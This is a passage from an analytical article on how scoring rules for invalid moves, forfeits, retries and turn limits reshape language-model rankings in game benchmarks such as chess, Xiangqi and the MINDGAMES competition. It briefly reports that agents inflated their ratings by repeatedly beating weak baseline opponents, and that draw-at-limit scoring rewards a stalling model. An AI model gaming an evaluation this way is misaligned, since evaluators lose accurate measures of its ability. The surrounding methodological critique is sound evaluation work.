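A reasonable standard is that the harness should treat all legal moves alike. A validator or a complete list of legal moves meets this standard because it excludes only illegal moves, but a filter that also removes weak moves does not. The standard is less useful when few moves are legal. For example, if a player in check has only one legal move, a list of legal moves reveals the answer.

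Running the same harness with random choices in place of the model's would show how much of the score comes from the harness alone. *ChessArena* includes a random player that allows this comparison when the harness lists the legal moves. The random player found a top move 14.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for o3, 25.9% for GPT-4.1 and 13.4% for Qwen3-8B. On this measure, o3 added about 44 percentage points to the random player's result, GPT-4.1 added 11, and Qwen3-8B added nothing. For a policy written in code, the random version would get the same score as the original, because the program never calls the model to choose a move.

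Some evaluators avoid the problem by withholding external tools. *TextQuests*, a text-adventure benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, does this to measure the language model more directly. The score is then easier to attribute to the model, but it may be less informative about the systems people actually use, which usually include a harness.

A harness can greatly improve a model's results. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, using the company's general-purpose harness, completed every level of a set of interactive puzzles that humans can fully solve. The stronger Claude Fable 5 had not completed all the puzzles without a harness. This comparison can't rank the two models, because only Opus 5 used a harness.

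Assigning credit is just as hard when a model first succeeds in a harness built for one game. In *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, the game's designer reports that the model, running in a custom harness, was the first to escape a ten-room dungeon. Running an older model several times in the same harness, and the new model in a plain one, would show how much the model and the harness each contributed. If only the combination succeeds, the score measures the two together, and the evaluator should publish the harness with it.

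## How forfeit and turn-limit rules change rankings

Evaluators who use the same harness and the same games can still rank models differently if they score unfinished games by different rules. A hypothetical example with two models shows how large the effect can be.

### A worked example

Suppose models X and Y each play many games against the same opponent, which never forfeits, and no game ends in a draw. X fails to finish 20% of its games and wins 70% of the rest. Y fails to finish 2% and wins 60% of the rest. If unfinished games count as losses, Y ranks higher, winning 58.8% of all its games to X's 56%. If the evaluator discards unfinished games, X ranks higher, with 70% to Y's 60%.

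The evaluator could also restart each failed game once. If the restarted game is just as likely to fail, X fails both times in 4% of cases and wins 67.2% overall, while Y wins almost exactly 60%.

A model that wins a share $p$ of its games has an Elo rating

$$400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

points above its opponent's. This gives the following ratings relative to the opponent:

| Rule | X | Y | Leader |
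|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are losses | +42 | +62 | Y by 20 |
| One restart | +125 | +70 | X by 54 |
| Failed games discarded | +147 | +70 | X by 77 |

Switching from the first rule to the last changes X's rating relative to Y's by about 97 points, even though both models' moves are the same. A player with a 97-point rating lead is expected to win about 64% of the available points in games between the two.

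Y's lead under the first rule is also hard to detect. An evaluator would need about 4,900 games per model for an 80% chance of confirming it, compared with about 350 for X's lead when failed games don't count. With 30 games per model, strict scoring would put the two models in the right order only slightly more than half the time.

The length of the games matters too, because the risk of a fatal error accumulates. A 1% risk on each move ends 18% of 20-move games, 33% of 40-move games and 55% of 80-move games. Suppose that X's and Y's failure rates come from 40-move games, with the same risk on every move. The risk is then about 0.56% per move for X and 0.05% for Y. If failures count as losses, their win rates in games of other lengths would be:

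| Moves per game | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62.6% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 56.0% | 58.8% |
| 80 | 44.8% | 57.6% |

X ranks higher than Y in games of up to about 30 moves, but lower in longer games. A designer who chooses a longer game therefore penalizes format errors more heavily, perhaps without intending to.

### Why retries help some models more than others

The restart in the example worked well for X because its second attempt was independent of its first. Real failures often have a lasting cause, such as a misunderstood format. Let $q$ be the probability that a model fails a particular game, which can vary from game to game. The probability that it fails both attempts is

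$$E[q^2] = (E[q])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(q).$$

If X has a 20% risk of failing in every game, the variance of that risk across games is zero and both attempts fail in 4% of games. If X instead always fails in one type of game, which makes up a fifth of the total, and never fails in the rest, the variance is 0.16 and both attempts fail in 20% of games, so the restart makes no difference.

Chai and colleagues found that models differ widely in how often they recover from rejected moves in Xiangqi. In the restricted setting, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 recovered from fewer than 5% of their rejected moves. Qwen 3.7 Max, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered from at least 88% of theirs, with or without the restrictions.

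The restricted setting's prompt described the wrong starting position, which probably explains much of the difference. A model that keeps planning from that position will keep proposing illegal moves, however many attempts it gets. The timing of the errors fits this explanation. In restricted games that the models did not win, rejected moves made up 29% of commands in the first quarter of the game and 33% in the last. On Game Arena, by contrast, most chess retries came late, when positions had become difficult.

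Model X's win rate would rise from 56% to only 56.7% with a 5% recovery rate, but to 68.3% with an 88% recovery rate. Even if Y recovered from all of its failures, X would overtake it by recovering from about 29% of its own. The same retry rule can therefore put either model first, depending on why X fails.

Restarting a whole game has the same weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro played each of the 119 sighted Xiangqi endgames three times and won 22.1% of the games. If the results had been independent, it would have won at least one of the three games in 52.7% of the endgames, but it did so in only 38.7%. The published counts also imply that after failing to win an endgame, it won another attempt at it only about 14% of the time. Most of these failures came from weak play rather than invalid actions, but they show that a second attempt at a hard position is usually less likely to succeed than a game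 from a different position.

### One competition, four penalties

The four games in the NeurIPS competition each had a different rule for invalid actions, so the same mistake could go unpenalized in one game and lose an agent the match in another.

| Game | What happens after an invalid action | Stage II games with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | The engine plays "cooperate" | 0 |
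| Colonel Blotto | The player gets one retry, then loses | 8.5% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue loses the game; other invalid actions cost a turn | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | A voter gets one retry, then leaves the game; the engine corrects the Detective and the Doctor | 50.3% |

The final scores on the three-game track match the plain average of each agent's TrueSkill ratings in those games, so a harsh rule in one game can affect the overall order. In the Efficient division, STARS finished second with 26.8 and RLGaming third with 25.8. A change of about three points in either agent's rating in a single game would have closed that one-point gap.

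STARS had its lowest rating in Codenames, where it gave illegal clues in 17 of 69 games and had no chance to correct them. It won 41% of its games there, compared with 58% for RLGaming. Without each agent's own forfeits, the win rates are 54% and 63%. Forfeits therefore account for almost half of the gap, so a single retry for illegal clues could have changed their Codenames ratings considerably.

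These Codenames results come from a division in which 43 of 74 games ended in an illegal clue, according to the summed counts for its five agents. The agents' published columns for errors by "opponents" total 129, exactly three for each failed game. Each failed game has three players besides the offender, one of whom is the offender's teammate, so the columns must include errors by teammates.

### A broken opponent in Colonel Blotto

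*MINDGAMES* describes the Colonel Blotto ranking as relatively easy to interpret because few games failed, which is true for the leading agents but not for the bottom of the Efficient division. Odyssean's agent forfeited 77 games there. The other four agents never forfeited, and they won 1, 2, 3 and 71 games by forfeit, which adds up to 77. Corleone's agent therefore got 71 wins from forfeits by Odyssean's agent, which could hardly make a valid move.

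| Agent | Games | Wins | Wins by forfeit | Win rate | Win rate in games without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 98 | 85 | 1 | 87% | 87% |
| STARS | 105 | 65 | 2 | 62% | 61% |
| RLGaming | 243 | 117 | 3 | 48% | 48% |
| Corleone | 183 | 73 | 71 | 40% | 2% |
| Odyssean | 79 | 1 | 0 | 1% | 50% (two games) |

The top three would keep their order without the forfeits. But Corleone's 40% win rate is almost no guide to how well it plays, since it won only two of the 112 games that its opponents did not forfeit. There is also no good evidence that it plays better than Odyssean, because at least 71 of their games ended in forfeits. The two probably met so often because the competition mostly matched agents with similar ratings.

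A more tolerant parser might also have changed the overall ranking. Odyssean averaged 16.6 on the three-game track, behind Corleone's 24.4. To catch up, it would have needed a Colonel Blotto rating of about 29 instead of 5.5. RLGaming reached 29.8 in that game, so Odyssean would have had to play well in addition to submitting readable moves.

### Surviving other players' errors in Secret Mafia

Other players' errors affected far more games in Secret Mafia. RLGaming's top-ranked agent made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129 of them, and at least one other player forfeited in 61 of those. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 in a normal game. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the ranking mainly reflects an agent's ability to survive other players' failures rather than its skill at deception or deduction.

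A forfeit can end a game so quickly partly because the mafia win as soon as they are at least as numerous as their opponents. The game starts with two mafia players and four others. If the mafia kill one of the four on the first night and another of them forfeits in the next vote, two players remain on each side and the mafia win. Without the forfeit, the mafia would normally have to persuade the group to vote out an innocent player.

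A disproportionate share of the errors came from the fifth-ranked agent, entered by the team Order of the Phoenix. It made errors in 111 of its 132 games and forfeited 43. The division ranked only seven agents and each game had six seats, so the leading agents must have played against it in most of their games.

| Agent | Win rate | Games it forfeited | Games in which another player forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|
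| RLGaming | 73% | 3% | 47% |
| Tungsten | 64% | 4% | 48% |
| Odyssean | 46% | 0 | 43% |
| Phoebus | 48% | 9% | 48% |
| Order of the Phoenix | 14% | 33% | 40% |

These figures support only part of the conclusion in *MINDGAMES*. Forfeits ended a large share of the games early and probably explain much of the last agent's poor record. But the top four agents met other players' forfeits about equally often and rarely forfeited themselves, so differences in forfeits cannot easily explain why RLGaming won 73% of its games and Odyssean only 46%. The gap must have another cause, such as better play in the few turns available or a luckier draw of roles, since the mafia players have an advantage.

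How well these agents play without forfeits remains very uncertain. RLGaming's agent won about 95 games. If those include all 61 in which another player forfeited, it won 34 of the other 69, or 49%. On the same assumption, Odyssean won three of its other 60 games. The true figures are probably higher, because a teammate's forfeit would make a win less likely, so the agents may have lost some of the forfeited games. The released logs could be used to count the wins without forfeits directly.

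### When to distrust a ranking

*MINDGAMES* proposes two warning signs: errors in more than roughly 30% of games and a median failure before half the expected length. Secret Mafia clearly shows both. In Codenames, 38.6% of games had errors, and failures came after three to four turns on average, about half the overall average of 6.5. Colonel Blotto failures also came early, but its error rate was only 8.5%. The Prisoner's Dilemma had no recorded errors.

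The two signs match the organisers' judgement of the four games, but they come from those same games in a single competition, so the agreement is not an independent test. *MINDGAMES* also defines the second sign by the median but reports averages, which a few long games can raise.

There are three further problems with a fixed 30% threshold:

- It depends on how the engine handles errors. Any game with a default action will pass, even if most of the models' replies are unreadable.
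- It is stricter for games with more players. If players fail independently, 30% of games will contain an error when each player fails in about 16% of two-player games, but in only 6% of six-player games.
- It can miss an affected agent. About 22% of the Efficient division's Colonel Blotto games failed, which is under the threshold, yet 97% of Corleone's wins came from forfeits.

A simple remedy for the last problem is to publish the share of each agent's wins that came from forfeits. In Colonel Blotto, this share was 1% for In2AI and 3% for both STARS and RLGaming, so Corleone would have stood out.

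### TrueSkill and total reward

The choice of rating also affects how much a forfeit counts. Besides TrueSkill, *MINDGAMES* reports total reward, which adds one point for each win and subtracts one for each loss, so all 71 forfeits count in full. Under TrueSkill, beating a much lower-rated opponent raises a rating only slightly, so each further forfeit by Odyssean should have helped Corleone's rating less.

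Total reward also depends on how many games an agent plays. Winning 60% of 100 games gives 20 points, while winning 55% of 400 games gives 40. On the three-game track, total rewards ranged from about −120 to +170, whereas TrueSkill ratings stayed between about 0 and 50.

In Secret Mafia, TrueSkill ratings and total rewards seemed to favour different divisions. *MINDGAMES* reports that agents in the Efficient division had positive ratings but total rewards near zero, while Unlimited agents had higher rewards and lower ratings. It attributes this partly to Efficient agents winning when their opponents failed.

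The published win rates don't fully fit that description. RLGaming's 95 wins and 35 losses should give its Efficient agent a total reward of 60. The Unlimited winner, from Phoebus, won 43 of 52 games, for a total of 34. Their ratings, 27.2 in one division and 13.9 in the other, don't show which agent is stronger, because Efficient agents played one another, while Unlimited agents also played baseline agents supplied by the organisers.

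Both measures count a win by forfeit as an ordinary win. The two can disagree because of the number of games or the strength of the opponents, so a disagreement is weak evidence that forfeits distorted a ranking.

Agents can also deliberately exploit unreliable or weak opponents. In Stage I, the organisers found that agents could inflate their ratings by repeatedly beating weak baseline agents that were always online. For Stage II, they fixed the baselines' ratings and mostly matched the teams' agents with one another. They estimate that more than 15 active agents per track would make the ratings more stable. The Efficient division ranked only five agents in Colonel Blotto and seven in Secret Mafia, so one broken agent could influence many results.

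### Games that run out of turns

When a game reaches its turn limit, the evaluator has to decide how to score the unfinished game. Kolasani and colleagues count a chess game that reaches 100 moves as a draw, which earns half a point. Qwen2.5-Max drew 29 of its 30 games against the random opponent and lost the other. Its games averaged 197 individual turns out of a possible 200, so nearly all of those draws must have come at the limit.

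Changing the value of either draws or forfeits completely reverses the order of these three models:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-Max | o3-mini (low effort) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeits lose, draws earn half a point | 48% | 37% | 32% |
| Forfeited games discarded, draws earn half a point | 48% | 58% | 77% |
| Forfeits and all draws lose | 0 | 10% | 23% |

Qwen2.5-Max never won a game but ranks first under the published rule because it made no fatal errors and was checkmated only once. DeepSeek-R1 won seven of its 31 games but forfeited 18. The last rule is harsher than one that penalizes only games that reach the turn limit, because it also counts stalemates and other ordinary draws as losses. The samples are also small, and excluding DeepSeek-R1's forfeits leaves it with only 13 games.

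Two players who choose random legal moves should each score about 50%, so Qwen2.5-Max's 48% indicates play at about the level of its random opponent, even though it looks respectable next to the other two scores. Counting a game that reaches the turn limit as a draw also benefits a model that stalls, since any player who expects to score less than half a point gains by prolonging the game to the limit.

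Counting a game that reaches the turn limit as a loss makes sense if the model should have been able to win in time. Chai and colleagues do this after 40 individual turns in their Xiangqi endgames. Every starting position allows a forced checkmate, and the longest takes 11 turns, so a model can play inefficiently and still win within the limit. The limit also has little effect on the results. Checkmates, stalemates, resignations and losses from invalid or missing commands account for about 97% of the sighted games that the models failed to win, so at most about 3% can have ended at the limit.

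This rule is harder to use when two models play each other. If both lose, their scores add up to zero, but the Elo formula assumes they add up to one. The evaluator then has to score the game as a draw or find a way to judge the final position.

A score for partial progress avoids an all-or-nothing decision. *V-ICAL Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one alongside a pass rate. Its 19 models watched short demonstration videos, then played 342 tasks in 37 environments, including Tetris, Flappy Bird and Atari games. A model got up to three retries after a malformed or unavailable action. The pass rate is the share of episodes that met a target, such as reaching a goal or surviving for a set time. The progress score runs from 0 to 100 and is adjusted if the player dies or the episode ends before the task is complete.

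Both measures use the same episodes, but they rank some models differently:

| Model | Pass rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 39% | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 35% | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27% | 16.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25% | 21.9 |

The top six models rank in the same order by pass rate and by progress, apart from a tie in pass rate. Qwen3.6-27B falls from 11th by pass rate to 15th by progress. In shooting games, it passed 36% of tasks, compared with 23% for random actions, but its progress score was 13.8, below the random player's 19.1. A player can probably meet some pass conditions in these games with little progress, for instance by staying alive.

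The averaging method may explain part of the reordering. Fan and colleagues define the pass rate as a share of all episodes, but their progress score gives every environment equal weight, however many tasks it has. The comparison also covers every kind of incomplete episode, so it doesn't isolate the effect of turn limits or format errors.

In chess, an evaluator could take partial credit from Stockfish's assessment of the final position. Kolasani and colleagues already use a formula from the chess site Lichess to turn such assessments into a chance of winning. It simplifies to

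$$\text{chance of winning} = \frac{100\%}{1+e^{-0.00368\,c}},$$

where $c$ is the player's advantage in hundredths of a pawn. A player who is ahead by nine pawns, about the value of a queen, has a 96.5% chance. At the move limit, that position would earn 0.965 points instead of 0.5.

The formula would be too generous to many of the models in these tests because it assumes a player who can turn an advantage into a win. A model that has failed to checkmate a random opponent in 100 moves may not be able to do that. An evaluator could get a more realistic value by letting the model play on from a sample of these positions and recording how often it wins.
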